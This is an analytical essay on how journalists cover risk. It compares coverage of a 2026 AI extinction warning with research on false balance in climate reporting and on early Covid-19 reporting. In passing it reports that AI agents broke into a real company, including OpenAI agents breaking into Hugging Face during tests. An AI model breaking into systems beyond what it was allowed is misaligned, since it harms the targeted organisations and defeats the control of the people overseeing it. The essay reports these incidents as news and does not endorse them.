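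Ball goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable. He reasonably points out that insiders also make absurdly optimistic forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, has dismayed people who develop drugs by predicting that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. A bad record of prediction is a reason to discount insiders' forecasts, whether optimistic or pessimistic, but it doesn't justify ignoring their descriptions of what their companies are doing. Reporters who followed Ball's rule strictly would also lose, as sources, most of the people who have seen unreleased models.

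Torres wants reporters to know where the warnings come from. Many figures in AI belong to, or have absorbed, a family of overlapping ideologies that Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym covering transhumanism, Rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three others. In Torres's account, the big AI companies began as attempts to create the "cosmic posthuman utopia" this worldview hopes for, and its adherents count anything that prevents such a future as an existential risk. By that definition, our species could disappear without an existential catastrophe, provided the right successors replaced it. Torres lists Coxon among the members of this movement who keep being given a platform by journalists.

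A reporter who knew this would ask better questions about what a laboratory means by "safe". It would have helped less with the claim that made the news, because Hubinger didn't use that term. He wrote that AI could "kill all humans", which leaves little room for a hidden definition. Where a belief comes from also doesn't determine whether it's true, and Torres doesn't dismiss the danger, arguing that even a superintelligence "aligned" with this worldview would probably cause human extinction. Some reporters did know about the background. Ramkumar told PBS viewers that a community focused on these risks existed, that many of its members worked at Anthropic, and that this annoyed others in Silicon Valley, but he didn't explain what the community believes.

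### How far reporters' knowledge explains the coverage

One of the four versions of the claim about expertise is that journalists who know little about AI produce more alarming coverage. The network anchors lend this some support, since they were generalists and chose the most frightening words. But Bennett was also a generalist, and his interview was calm. Axios, whose staff report on AI constantly, published an explainer on how AI might kill everyone. There is less support for the version that journalists who know little about AI are more dismissive of the risk. The most sceptical treatment in *Fortune* came from its senior AI reporter, and Gizmodo's "Doomlord" came from the technology press.

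Dependence on sources fits the coverage better. Coxon and Hubinger supplied the claim, the number and much of the vocabulary, and most outlets passed these on with little checking, whether or not their reporters had covered AI for years. The outlets that added something had usually consulted someone outside the laboratories, as *Scientific American* did. This differs somewhat from the capture that Max Read worries about, because the reporters with good contacts were relaying an attack on two of the companies they cover. The episode provides no evidence about training programmes such as the Tarbell fellowship. The warning began with a post on X and an interview in the *Wall Street Journal*, and it reached its largest audiences through general news programmes.

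The comparison with February is more informative than any of these matches. ABC had covered that month's resignation at greater length than its first item on Coxon, and its journalists can't have lost much knowledge of AI in seven months, so their expertise can't explain a sudden change in coverage. The changes happened outside the newsroom. Agents had broken into a real company, a senior employee had publicly agreed with the person resigning, and three rival chief executives had asked for a slowdown.

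For the same reason, researchers can't tell from this episode whether better-informed journalists would have covered it differently. Any reporter, expert or not, would have had to lead with the chief executives' appeal. The original claim also came from insiders, so a frightening report could come from a reporter's misunderstanding or accurately describe what Hubinger wrote. To separate the two, researchers would need a case in which the evidence was public and fairly settled, so that they could compare each article with what scientists knew at the time.

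## Climate change: false balance and specialist reporters

Climate coverage can be checked against the science in a way that the September 2026 coverage couldn't, because the evidence is public and scientists have long agreed on the main points. Researchers have compared thousands of articles with what scientists knew. Two of those researchers also questioned reporters and read what those reporters had written, which nobody appears to have done for AI. Reporters who knew more about the climate seem to have covered it more accurately, but the evidence for this is less direct than people tend to assume when they cite climate coverage as a warning.

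### Two sides in four American newspapers

Most complaints about false balance go back to one study of modest size, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). Boykoff and Boykoff searched the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002, excluding columns, editorials and letters. They found 3,543 stories and sampled 636, of which 340 dealt with whether people contribute to the warming. They used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as their standard.

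| How the story treated human causes | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Only the argument that people contribute | 5.9% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.3% |
| Roughly equal attention to both sides | 52.7% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.2% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought that the stories closest to the science quoted both sides but emphasised human causes. They objected to giving a small group of sceptics about as much attention as nearly everybody else. A *Los Angeles Times* story from 1992, for example, reported that some scientists believed carbon dioxide was dangerously overheating the planet, but that sceptics saw no evidence of anything beyond natural variation. Both statements are accurate, but a reader would still think the two camps were about the same size.

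In an essay that Transformer excerpts, Hashim blames journalists for failing to respond adequately to James Hansen's 1988 warning. The yearly figures don't fit that account well. In 1988 and 1989 the great majority of stories emphasised human causes, as scientists did. Stories giving both sides equal attention became dominant in 1990, and coverage then differed significantly from the scientific consensus in every year up to 2002.

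Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change in American coverage to politics. It happened within a year, too quickly to be explained by reporters forgetting what they knew about carbon dioxide. Once governments began to discuss cutting emissions, a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became prominent, and officials replaced scientists as newspapers' most-cited sources. In 1998, a leaked plan showed that oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed to spend $600,000 on influencing journalists. They would measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

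Critics noticed a flaw in the study early. Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories on how to respond to climate change, found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from voluntary measures to mandatory cuts, and called this a failure too. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (Inkstain, 2008) accepts that newspapers had mishandled the science but argues that what ought to be done is a separate question. This seems right. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but the choice between a tax, a ban and a voluntary scheme also depends on what each costs and who pays, so a reporter should expect several reasonable answers.

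The 53% figure needs a smaller correction. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the IPCC's finding of a "discernible" human effect on the climate, which was published in 1996. Giving equal attention to natural causes was therefore a less obvious mistake in 1991 than in 2001.

### The decline of balanced reporting

People kept citing the 2004 study long after newspapers had changed. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, counted 808 citations since 2016, often as evidence that the problem continued. They repeated the analysis with 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published from 2005 to 2019. After excluding articles that took no position on the causes of climate change, they found that 90% of the remaining 2,662 presented people as the main cause, 5.6% were balanced, and 4.2% denied or minimised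 the human role.

The 5.6% and the earlier 53% aren't directly comparable. Only the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* appear in both studies, and McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials. They also counted an article as accurate if it took human causes for granted, as in a report on a senator's plan to cap emissions. But the fall is too large for these differences to explain all of it. Balanced articles made up 6.9% at the *New York Times* and 3.9% at the *Washington Post*. An intermediate study by Maxwell Boykoff found that the balanced share in American newspapers dropped from more than a third in 2003 to about 3% in 2006. A change that fast looks more like editors abandoning a habit than reporters gradually learning the science, although these counts can't distinguish the two.

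Some of the remaining balance may not be a fault. One of the examples is a 2014 report in the London *Times* on Richard Lindzen, a retired professor of meteorology, who told MPs that climate change posed no risk to mankind. The committee's chairman disagreed. A reporter covering that hearing could hardly have left Lindzen out.

Accuracy fell to 82% in 2010, after hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and reached 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement. It varied more between newspapers. Accuracy was 97% at the *Toronto Star* and 95% at the *Guardian*, but 71% at Canada's *National Post* and 73% at Britain's *Daily Mail*. At the last two, both right-leaning, articles that denied or minimised the human role outnumbered balanced ones by about two to one, so false balance was not the main source of inaccuracy.

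Studies that code one article at a time can also miss bias in what becomes news. McAllister and colleagues cite Wetts, who found that three national newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. The newspapers could have shown this bias even if every resulting article was accurate about the causes of warming.

### Counting contrarians

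Researchers often use the term "contrarians" for people who publicly reject the consensus on climate change. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared how often about 100,000 English-language articles on climate change named 386 contrarians and 386 highly cited climate scientists. They then repeated the comparison with the 224 contrarians who had at least one paper in the study's research database and the 224 most cited scientists.

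| People compared | Outlets | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All, including blogs | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group | All, including blogs | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The top row gives the study's headline result, that contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists. It's also the least informative row, because Petersen and colleagues chose the two groups in different ways. They took contrarians from the speakers at a sceptical think tank's conferences, the authors of a report written to rival the IPCC's, and the profiles on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. People usually get onto such lists by being active in public, and some of these were politicians or business people.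 Scientists qualified through citations alone, and somebody can collect thousands of those without ever speaking to a reporter. (The same was true of the AI academics in the Reuters Institute's study.)

In their *Addendum* (2020), Petersen and colleagues acknowledged that showing only that these contrarians had more media visibility would be tautological, given how they had selected the groups. They also explained that they had counted names without considering context, so an article that rebutted a contrarian's argument still added to that contrarian's total.

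The bottom row is the fairest comparison because it covers people with some research record, in outlets that employ professional journalists. In that row, the scientists appeared in 38% more articles, a small lead given that their papers had 7.6 times as many citations.

### What reporters knew

Kris Wilson (2000), in *Drought, debate, and uncertainty*, tested reporters' knowledge of climate change against the scientific consensus, which researchers have yet to do for AI risk. Reporters who covered the environment full-time and relied mainly on scientists as sources had the most accurate knowledge. Many of the others were confused about both the basic science and how certain it was, according to a summary in Corbett and Durfee's *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science* (2004). Wilson concluded that reporters exaggerated the debate and underplayed the agreement.

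Reporters may have picked up this confusion from other newspaper stories. According to a summary of Wilson's work quoted by RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, reporters learned about climate change mostly from newspapers. Interviews with scientists and research journals came a distant second and third. A reporter who read newspaper coverage of global warming in the 1990s would have seen it presented as a debate with two sides, and would probably have written the next story the same way.

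Experience and qualifications don't always help. Wilson later studied television weather presenters and found that their personal perspectives shaped what they thought about climate change, while years of experience, science degrees and professional accreditation did not, according to the University of Texas at Austin's summary, *Personal views have strongest impact on television weathercaster knowledge* (2003). Forecasting the weather and explaining climate change take different skills, but most viewers would have taken the presenters for experts on both.

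Even reporters who know the science may not reflect it in their coverage. In 1995 James Dearing studied American newspaper coverage of claims by three scientific mavericks, including an alternative theory about the cause of AIDS, and surveyed the journalists who wrote it. They knew that the mavericks weren't credible but covered them neutrally, which made the claims look more respectable. Dearing attributed this to the news value of conflict and an American fondness for outsiders.

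### Specialists and occasional writers

Brüggemann and Engesser (2014), in *Between Consensus and Denial*, surveyed people who wrote about climate change for leading outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Agreement with the scientific consensus was particularly strong among the most prolific writers, who produced about two thirds of the coverage, while scepticism persisted among those who wrote about it only occasionally.

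Brüggemann and Engesser (2017), in *Beyond false balance*, compared the views of 62 journalists with 747 articles they wrote in 2011 and 2012. The journalists rated how well founded four statements were: the world is warming, people are largely responsible, this will cause major problems, and emissions must fall sharply. Coders checked whether each article supported or challenged the same statements. The correlation between a journalist's answers and articles was 0.49, so differences in belief were associated with about a quarter of the variation in what the journalists wrote.

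By then false balance had almost disappeared from these outlets. Hardly any articles in a larger set of 936 openly debated the four statements. Contrarians still appeared in nearly a fifth of the articles, but in 69% of those the writer put them in a negative light. One *Guardian* blog post, for example, reported a sceptic's claim that there had been no warming for 15 years and added "(yawn)". Brüggemann and Engesser call this dismissive quotation. Writers who sided with contrarians tended to repeat their arguments without quoting them. Left-leaning quality papers therefore quoted contrarians in 20% of articles and right-leaning ones in 6%. Yet 14% of articles in the right-leaning papers disputed the warming itself, and none in the left-leaning papers did. Counting names, as Petersen and colleagues did, would have made the left-leaning papers look more favourable to contrarians than the right-leaning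 ones.

None of these studies compares how often specialists and generalists wrote falsely balanced stories. That specialists did so less often has to be inferred from Wilson's finding that full-time reporters knew more, the 2014 finding that frequent writers were more likely to accept the science, and the 2017 finding that those who accepted it wrote accordingly. In *A Farewell to Balance*, Brüggemann supports this conclusion from his own knowledge of the field, writing that false balance had mostly gone from places such as the science pages of elite newspapers, where reporters had some scientific background, but that denial survived on the opinion pages.

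Brüggemann also explains why a knowledgeable reporter might not be enough to prevent false balance. Balance is a rule from American political reporting, where there are two parties to quote, and editors with a political background impose it on science reporters. Television favors it too, because a debate creates conflict, which holds an audience, and lets the host act as a neutral moderator. In 2014, for example, CNN responded to a national climate assessment by having Bill Nye, a popular science educator, debate an economist from the conservative Heritage Foundation. A better-informed host would still have had to moderate a debate between two opposing guests.

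Selection could account for part of the specialists' advantage. People who find climate science convincing have more reason to ask for the beat and stay on it, and none of these researchers tracked reporters from before they joined the beat. Brüggemann and Engesser sent their questionnaire in the autumn of 2012, after most of the articles had appeared, so the 0.49 can't establish that belief came first. They also excluded the most occasional writers, those with fewer than two relevant articles.

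Brüggemann and Engesser also checked for selection bias among respondents, since only 36% of the journalists they invited had replied, and those might have been unusually keen on the science. The 747 articles by respondents scored 0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that an article supported all four statements. A larger set of 936 articles scored 0.57, and they report that the difference was not statistically significant. The larger set appears to contain the smaller one. If so, the 189 added articles, from outlets where few or no journalists had replied, must have averaged only about 0.37. A low score can mean that an article didn't mention the four statements, so this isn't proof of denial, but the respondents do seem to have been more favourable to the science than the check suggests.

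Writing often about climate change does not guarantee knowledge of it either. Christopher Booker, a columnist at the *Daily Telegraph*, wrote nearly half of the British articles in the sample that challenged the consensus. He had no expertise from the science beat, so Brüggemann and Engesser attribute his freedom to write them to his popularity with like-minded readers. They think denial on that scale needed a contrarian author, a right-leaning newspaper and a country where prominent people backed the same view.

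On balance, the climate evidence favours the idea that reporters who know less are more dismissive, which is Hashim's fear about AI. It can't establish that the same is true of AI, because learning about the climate made reporters more concerned only because the evidence was concerning. It also doesn't rule out Max Read's worry about reporters' closeness to their sources. Brüggemann and Engesser found in 2014 that journalists' attitudes were associated with the sources they used, and they describe climate reporters and scientists as one community with a shared interpretation. Read would probably call that capture in coverage of AI. In climate coverage, there are good grounds for calling it learning, since people outside the community can check the temperature records.

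### What balance does to readers

Corbett and Durfee ran an early experiment on whether reporting a controversy makes readers less certain. They randomly assigned 209 people to read one of four versions of a newspaper story about global warming. One version added a controversy, one added context (broadly, information about how a finding fits with other research), one added both, and one had neither.

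Readers of the version with context alone were the most certain about global warming, significantly more so than the two least certain groups, who read the plain version or the one with controversy alone. Leaving out the sceptic therefore did not make up for failing to explain which side the evidence supported. The experiment measured reactions to a single story, and people with strong environmental views seemed to be less swayed. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022) describes later research there that supports the concern about false balance, finding that presenting both sides can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus.

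It is much harder to determine whether false balance misled the American public as a whole. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who pointed out that in repeated surveys Americans had accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. The polls that Corbett and Durfee collected support him only in part. In a 2001 survey by the National Science Foundation, 77% of adults believed that global warming was real, but Gallup found in March 2002 that 61% thought it was happening. Both figures are majorities but well below the level of agreement among scientists. Neither poll can show how much of that gap newspapers caused.

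### Expert agreement on climate and on AI

To call coverage falsely balanced, one has to know what the experts think, and many researchers have measured expert opinion on climate change. McAllister and colleagues cite studies in which 97% of relevant experts agreed that people contribute to climate change. In a survey of 1,900 scientists, about 90% of the most expert respondents agreed with the stronger claim that human greenhouse gas emissions were the dominant cause of recent warming, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Contrarians Overrepresented in Media Coverage, New Survey Finds*. Petersen and colleagues cite another survey, of about 3,000 earth scientists, in which agreement was highest among the most expert climatologists. This pattern is useful to reporters because it suggests that the dissenters mostly know less about the subject.

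AI researchers were far more divided in 2022, when AI Impacts ran the survey whose figures Weiss-Blatt later checked. Half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey is now old, its response rate was low, and many researchers may have changed their minds since. But it does show that reporters covering AI risk started with much less expert agreement than climate reporters had.

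Both camps also include eminent researchers. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while Yann LeCun spent years doubting that human-level AI was close. People also disagree about who the relevant experts on AI risk are, whereas there was little doubt that climatologists were the right people to ask about the climate. Ball, for example, objects to relying on people who build AI.

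The questions in the two kinds of survey also differ. Climate scientists say whether they accept an explanation for warming that instruments have already recorded. AI researchers estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and reporters can easily group those estimates to support different headlines. Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey. Forty put the chance of extinction at 1%, 35 put it at 10%, and 25 put it at 30%. One newspaper could report that 60% of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone. Another could report that all 100 think humanity is more likely to survive than not. Both reports would be correct, but they would leave out that the highest estimate was 30 times the lowest.

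The break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic give reporters some hard evidence about AI, but only about what existing agents will do under certain conditions. Predicting that AI will kill everyone requires a series of further claims about things that haven't happened. Climate projections also involve inference and uncertainty, but they start from about 150 years of rising temperatures.

Hashim could reply that AI should be compared with the climate debate of 1988, when a reporter who waited for an IPCC report would have been two years late. This is a fair answer to anyone who says journalists should ignore a danger until the experts agree. But Hansen was saying that warming had already begun, which other scientists could check, and he is famous because he turned out to be right. The mavericks in Dearing's study also defied established opinion, and one of them was wrong about AIDS. A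 warning from a minority deserves investigation, but nobody can tell from its unpopularity whether it is right.

Financial motives are also a poor guide to which position on AI risk is right, because a reporter can construct one for almost any position. They were more useful in climate coverage, where a reporter who knew about the leaked 1998 plan had good reason to be suspicious of doubt, because the fossil fuel industry was paying to spread it.

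### When equal weight is accurate

Brüggemann recommends an alternative to automatic balance that researchers call weight-of-evidence reporting. The reporter finds out whether the relevant experts disagree and where most of the evidence lies, then gives each view the prominence that this justifies. Equal weight is accurate if the experts are divided and neither side has much better evidence, but it's an error if nearly all of them agree for reasons that others could check.

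Climate change and AI each contain both settled and open questions, so a reporter has to judge separately for each question whether experts agree, even within a single article. *Frequent but Accurate*, a study of uncertainty and disagreement in print news, lists the severity of the effects of climate change among topics without a scientific consensus.

| Claim | What a reporter can consult | Would equal weight for a denial mislead? |
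|---|---|---|
| People are the main cause of recent warming | Temperature records, IPCC reports, surveys of experts | Yes |
| A carbon tax is the best response | Estimates of cost, and people's values | Usually not |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Accounts of the incident | Yes |
| The chance that AI kills everyone within ten years exceeds 10% | Arguments, and estimates that vary widely | Not on present evidence, though two sides are too few |

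Coverage of the table's last claim needs more than two speakers because people hold more than two positions on it. A programme that pairs somebody who expects extinction with somebody who finds the idea absurd leaves out everyone who puts the chance at 2% or 15% and considers that alarming. It's better to report the range of estimates and explain which assumption separates the low ones from the high ones. Brüggemann and Engesser similarly thought the contest between "warners" and "deniers" in climate coverage might be crowding out more useful debates about policy.

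A reporter can start to find out which case applies by splitting a broad warning into claims that could be true or false separately. For each claim, the reporter can check whether anyone has measured the thing in question or only predicted it. If there is a survey of experts, its wording and response rate matter as much as the result, and so does whether agreement rises among people who have studied that exact question. The reporter can then put the best objection to each side and see whether the answer contains evidence. Most of this takes time and some familiarity with the field, which gives specialists an advantage, although an editor who wants a story about conflict can still cancel that advantage.

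By this standard, AFP was right to correct Trump on climate change in its report on his "hoax" posts, and right not to correct him in the same way on AI, because no equally short phrase would have been accurate. The reporter could have added a sentence saying that researchers disagree widely about the chance of extinction, and that some researchers at the companies building the technology consider it substantial.

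## Covid-19: early reassurance and later alarm

Climate reporters had decades to learn what scientists agreed on, but reporters covering Covid-19 had about ten weeks, and scientists were still working it out themselves. In January and February 2020, many American news organisations told readers to worry about flu instead. By the summer, the biggest ones were publishing gloomy stories whether infections were rising or falling. American news organisations therefore drew complaints both that they played down the danger and that they were alarmist, and people now make the same two complaints about AI coverage.

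The same critic sometimes faults the press for both early reassurance and later alarm. *Wrong From the Start* (2021), published by the conservative opinion site PJ Media, accuses the press of creating the "hysteria" that led to lockdowns, then lists headlines from January 2020 in which news outlets told people not to worry.

### January to March 2020

The table shows some of those headlines alongside what scientists and other journalists were saying. Most of the experts' statements come from KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*, which looked back at the outbreak about a year after it began.

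| Date | Who | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Daniel Lucey, infectious disease specialist | Calls the outbreak "Disease X", a term for an unknown germ that could cause a devastating epidemic |
| 24 January | William Schaffner, professor of preventive medicine | "The risk is trivial" |
| 24 January | Howard Markel, historian of medicine, in the *Washington Post* | The virus may be neither highly contagious nor very deadly |
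| 26 January | Vox | Experts see no cause for alarm in five American cases |
| 28 January | BuzzFeed | Worry about the flu instead |
| 2 February | *New York Times* | Experts think a pandemic increasingly likely |
| 6 February | Kelsey Piper, Vox | A "nightmare pandemic" is unlikely but possible |
| 18 February | Podcast from the medical journal *JAMA* | Flu is the more serious problem in the United States |
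| 25 February | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Spread in the United States is a matter of when, and disruption may be severe |
| 2 March | Paul Offit, vaccine scientist, on PBS | Can't imagine the virus doing a tenth of the damage flu does each year |

Offit's remark is the hardest to excuse. On the same day, CJR's *The Sunday shows fail to link the coronavirus and the campaign* (2020) noted the first two deaths in the United States and reported that a local scientist believed the virus had been spreading undetected in Washington state for six weeks. By the end of May, Covid had killed about 100,000 Americans, whereas flu kills up to 61,000 in a year.

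The headlines that critics collect include different kinds of mistakes. PJ Media's list also includes a Vox headline of 23 January saying that travel bans don't work against diseases like this one, but someone could believe that and still be very frightened of the virus. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins, who began writing about the virus on 20 January and thought from the start that nobody could contain it, dismissed the American ban on travel from China as "window dressing". He and Vox may have been wrong about travel bans.

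The comparison with flu was accurate for January. Piper also made it, writing that the coronavirus had killed fewer people that month than flu had, but she added that it might kill more in February and that nobody yet understood how far it would spread. BuzzFeed used much the same fact to give readers advice in its headline.

### Why the experts were wrong

Reporters who played the virus down had usually called somebody qualified, as journalism teachers tell them to. Schaffner made his "trivial" remark to KFF Health News itself, under its earlier name.

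The specialists reasoned from the last two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. People with those diseases became contagious only once they had symptoms, and they soon felt ill enough to go to hospital, so doctors could isolate them before they infected many others. Covid spread from people who felt well. Early reports of this met scepticism, partly because scientists wanted corroboration before overturning what they thought they knew. The United States had also suffered little from SARS, MERS, Ebola, Zika and bird flu over the previous two decades. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law who admits he underestimated the virus, said there had been "a lot of fire alarms with no fire".

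Some experts were more worried than they sounded. Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, told KFF Health News that experts hesitated to call Covid-19 the big pandemic "for fear of seeming alarmist". A reporter can quote such experts accurately and still understate the danger. Jacob Coxon later said much the same about senior people in AI laboratories.

Quoting an expert helps only if their expertise covers the question. Schaffner and Offit knew a great deal about infectious disease and vaccines, and Markel knew the history of epidemics. Readers wanted to know how easily a virus that nobody had studied would spread, and in January none of the three had the fact needed to answer that. Adalja's expertise was closer to the question. In 2018 he had led a project on which features allow a new virus to cause a pandemic, and the new coronavirus had most of them: it passed easily between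 people through the air, it killed a noticeable share of those infected, and there was no vaccine, treatment or existing immunity.

In January, reporters could not have known that Adalja and Lucey would turn out to be right. Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading infectious disease scientist, still thinks it was reasonable to expect something like SARS. But a reporter could have asked Schaffner what he knew about this virus, as opposed to earlier ones, that made the risk trivial. Lucey emailed a warning to journalists, doctors and public health officials but "just got silence".

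### Whether the press sounded the alarm

Jacob Nelson, who studies journalism and its audiences, rejected the usual complaint about the coverage in an article of 27 March, *The news media sounded the alarm on coronavirus for months* (Nelson 2020). He argued that the biggest American news organisations had reported the dangers diligently but many people hadn't believed them. In a mid-March poll, only 56% of Americans called the virus a real threat, and 38% thought it had been blown out of proportion. Nelson attributed this to distrust of the news media. The share of Americans who trust the media had fallen from 72% in 1977 to 41%.

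The warnings Nelson describes did exist. Donald McNeil, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, wrote the article of 2 February in the table, which compared the virus to the Spanish flu of 1918. But Nelson doesn't count articles, and the counts weaken his case. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (Hart, Chinn and Soroka, 2020) found that until early March, no more than 10% of the daily stories in its sample of newspapers and network news focused on Covid. A reader in February could have found McNeil's article, but would have seen far more news about other subjects. By mid-March, Covid's share of the stories was over 40%.

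The polls also don't establish that distrust was the cause. Someone who told a pollster in March that the threat was overblown may have distrusted the *Times*, or may simply have believed a reassuring article from January.

Newsrooms also lacked people who could judge what the experts told them. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that after a decade of cuts many outlets had few or no science and health reporters, so political and general reporters had to take over. According to MDedge, Roxanne Khamsi, a former chief news editor of *Nature Medicine*, was one of the few journalists who resisted the line about flu early on. Her case and McNeil's fit the idea that reporters who know less are more dismissive. Others who warned early fit it less well, since Piper wasn't a medical reporter and the most persistent early warnings on American television came from Tucker Carlson,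 a political commentator on Fox News.

### A failure of reasoning

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave a different explanation in the spring of 2020. His Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* argues that nobody should blame journalists for failing to foresee the pandemic, because the best forecasters failed too. On 20 February, a group of "superforecasters", who had exceptional records in forecasting contests, gave only a 3% chance of 200,000 cases within a month. The stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier.

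Alexander blames journalists and officials for responding to uncertainty by assuming there would be no disaster unless someone could prove otherwise. He accepts that reporters should mostly relay what experts think and shouldn't try to out-argue doctors about medicine, but he would ask them how confident the experts had been. If the answer was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people, he thinks that should have been the headline.

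Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reporter's sources in early February had put the chance of a pandemic that killed 500,000 Americans at 10%, and had otherwise expected very few deaths. The average toll would be 50,000, about as many as die in a bad flu season. The reporter could accurately have written either that the virus probably wouldn't be serious or that it was as big a worry as the flu, but only the second would have led people to prepare.

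Alexander's best examples are Piper and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. Piper wrote that the worst case probably wouldn't happen, which was wrong, but she also urged people to prepare for it and officials to stop telling them to relax. Tufekci gave a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, citing a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, since she had said only that the outbreak might be terrible.

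Public health officials would worry more about false alarms. The epidemiologist Mark Wilson told KFF Health News that people stop paying attention if you cry wolf too often, and Fauci asked what ordinary people would have done if he had told them to close the country over three or four cases. Alexander's rule works well for cheap precautions such as stocking up on rice, which costs little if the virus never arrives. He also says that an uncertain reporter in February should have concluded that large gatherings must "definitely" stop, but that conclusion requires an estimate of the harm stopping them would do, which he doesn't give.

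His question would still have improved the coverage, and reporters don't need to know virology to ask it. But the number alone isn't enough, as the coverage of Evan Hubinger's 10% showed.

### Did LessWrong see it coming?

Alexander met Piper through LessWrong, an online forum about probabilistic reasoning, and thinks this is no coincidence. LessWrong is the centre of the rationalist movement, and people there were discussing extinction from AI long before newspapers were. Some of its members believe the community saw the pandemic coming before almost everyone else. If they were right, that would be some reason to listen to the community's warnings about AI.

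The forum's archive gives the belief little support. The first post filed under Covid was cautious in tone and recommended vitamins. The next appeared on 5 February, and posters didn't express serious worry until the second half of the month. The best-known call to prepare went up on 28 February, three days after the CDC's warning and San Francisco's declaration of an emergency, and almost four weeks after McNeil's article.

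Defenders of the rationalists can point to Dominic Cummings, then one of the most powerful people in the British government, who has credited them with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. This is evidence that he read them, and they may have done some good, but plenty of scientists could have told him the same. Individuals may also have done better than the forum. Alexander passes on a list of people who got things right on Twitter, including Eliezer Yudkowsky. But the list also includes Bill Gates, and it was drawn up afterwards, so it leaves out the clever people who said nothing or were wrong. Alexander admits that he published no prediction and gives himself a B-minus.

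### Bad news in good weeks

Once the pandemic had taken hold, the complaint shifted from false reassurance to excessive alarm. In *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020) analysed the tone of about 20,000 English-language articles and television transcripts from January to July 2020. They trained a program to classify stories by the short phrases they contained, using 200 articles that people had marked as strongly positive or strongly negative. It classed 91% of the stories from major American outlets as negative, compared with 54% from major outlets abroad and 65% from scientific journals. The Independent's *Is the media making you feel worse about Covid?* reports figures from a later version of the study, which were 87% for national American outlets, 51% for international ones and 53% for regional American ones.

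The tone of American coverage didn't follow the epidemic. From late April to late June, while national case numbers were falling, major American outlets ran more than five stories about rising cases for every one about falling cases. Politics didn't explain the negativity, because Fox News was about as negative as CNN. The most-read Covid articles at the *New York Times* were far more negative than the average article, so Sacerdote and colleagues conclude that outlets were giving readers what they wanted. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's first explanation for frightening AI headlines was similar.

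The 91% figure may be too high. One of the phrases that marked an article as negative was "White House", which is much more common in American political news than in British or Indian papers, so the program may have counted some stories as negative because they were about the American government. On a simpler measure, the share of negative words, major American outlets were still more negative than foreign ones, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The program also rated the journals more negative than the foreign press, but by share of negative words they were much less negative on vaccines, the only Covid subject for which the researchers collected journal articles.

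Much of the bad news in 2020 was accurate, so negative stories alone don't show distortion. The vaccine coverage is better evidence. The *Oxford Mail*, a local British paper, reported on 18 February that scientists at Oxford might be able to develop a vaccine quickly. The first report on that work that Sacerdote and colleagues could find at a major American outlet was published by CNN on 23 April. It began with England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, calling the chance of a vaccine or treatment within the next calendar year "incredibly small". Pfizer announced a successful vaccine trial less than seven months later. As with flu in January, the journalists had quoted a highly qualified person whose forecast was poor, but this time the error made the news more frightening.

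Coverage was also alarmist outside the United States. A study described in The Conversation found that South African front pages from March 2020 onwards were mostly alarmist and sensationalist, and told readers little about what they could do.

*The Pandemic Interpreter* (Adler-Bell, 2022) profiled David Leonhardt, a former business reporter whose morning newsletter for the *New York Times* reached about five million people. Leonhardt thought his colleagues had a "bad-news bias", and by early 2022 he was arguing that most remaining restrictions did more harm than good. Public health experts called his work irresponsible. They had some cause, since he had several times announced that Covid was in retreat shortly before a new wave.

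The dispute was only partly about the virus. Epidemiologists could estimate how many lives another month of closed schools might save. Whether that was worth the lost learning also depended on questions about education and what people value, on which epidemiologists have no special authority. Leonhardt's experience with economics was relevant to those questions, though it didn't help him predict the next variant.

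### Politicians and scientists as sources

Hart and colleagues studied 6,985 American stories from March to May 2020 that mentioned Covid at least three times. They counted words associated with politicians ("Trump", "Democrat") and with scientists ("Fauci", "professor"). In newspapers, mentions of politicians rose sharply in the second week of March and stayed above mentions of scientists. Network television mentioned scientists about as often as politicians, or more often, depending on the word list. Newspaper stories about Covid contained 1.59 words per article from a general list of political words, slightly more than the 1.33 in recent stories about global warming. Covid coverage became that political in about a week, compared with many years for coverage of global warming.

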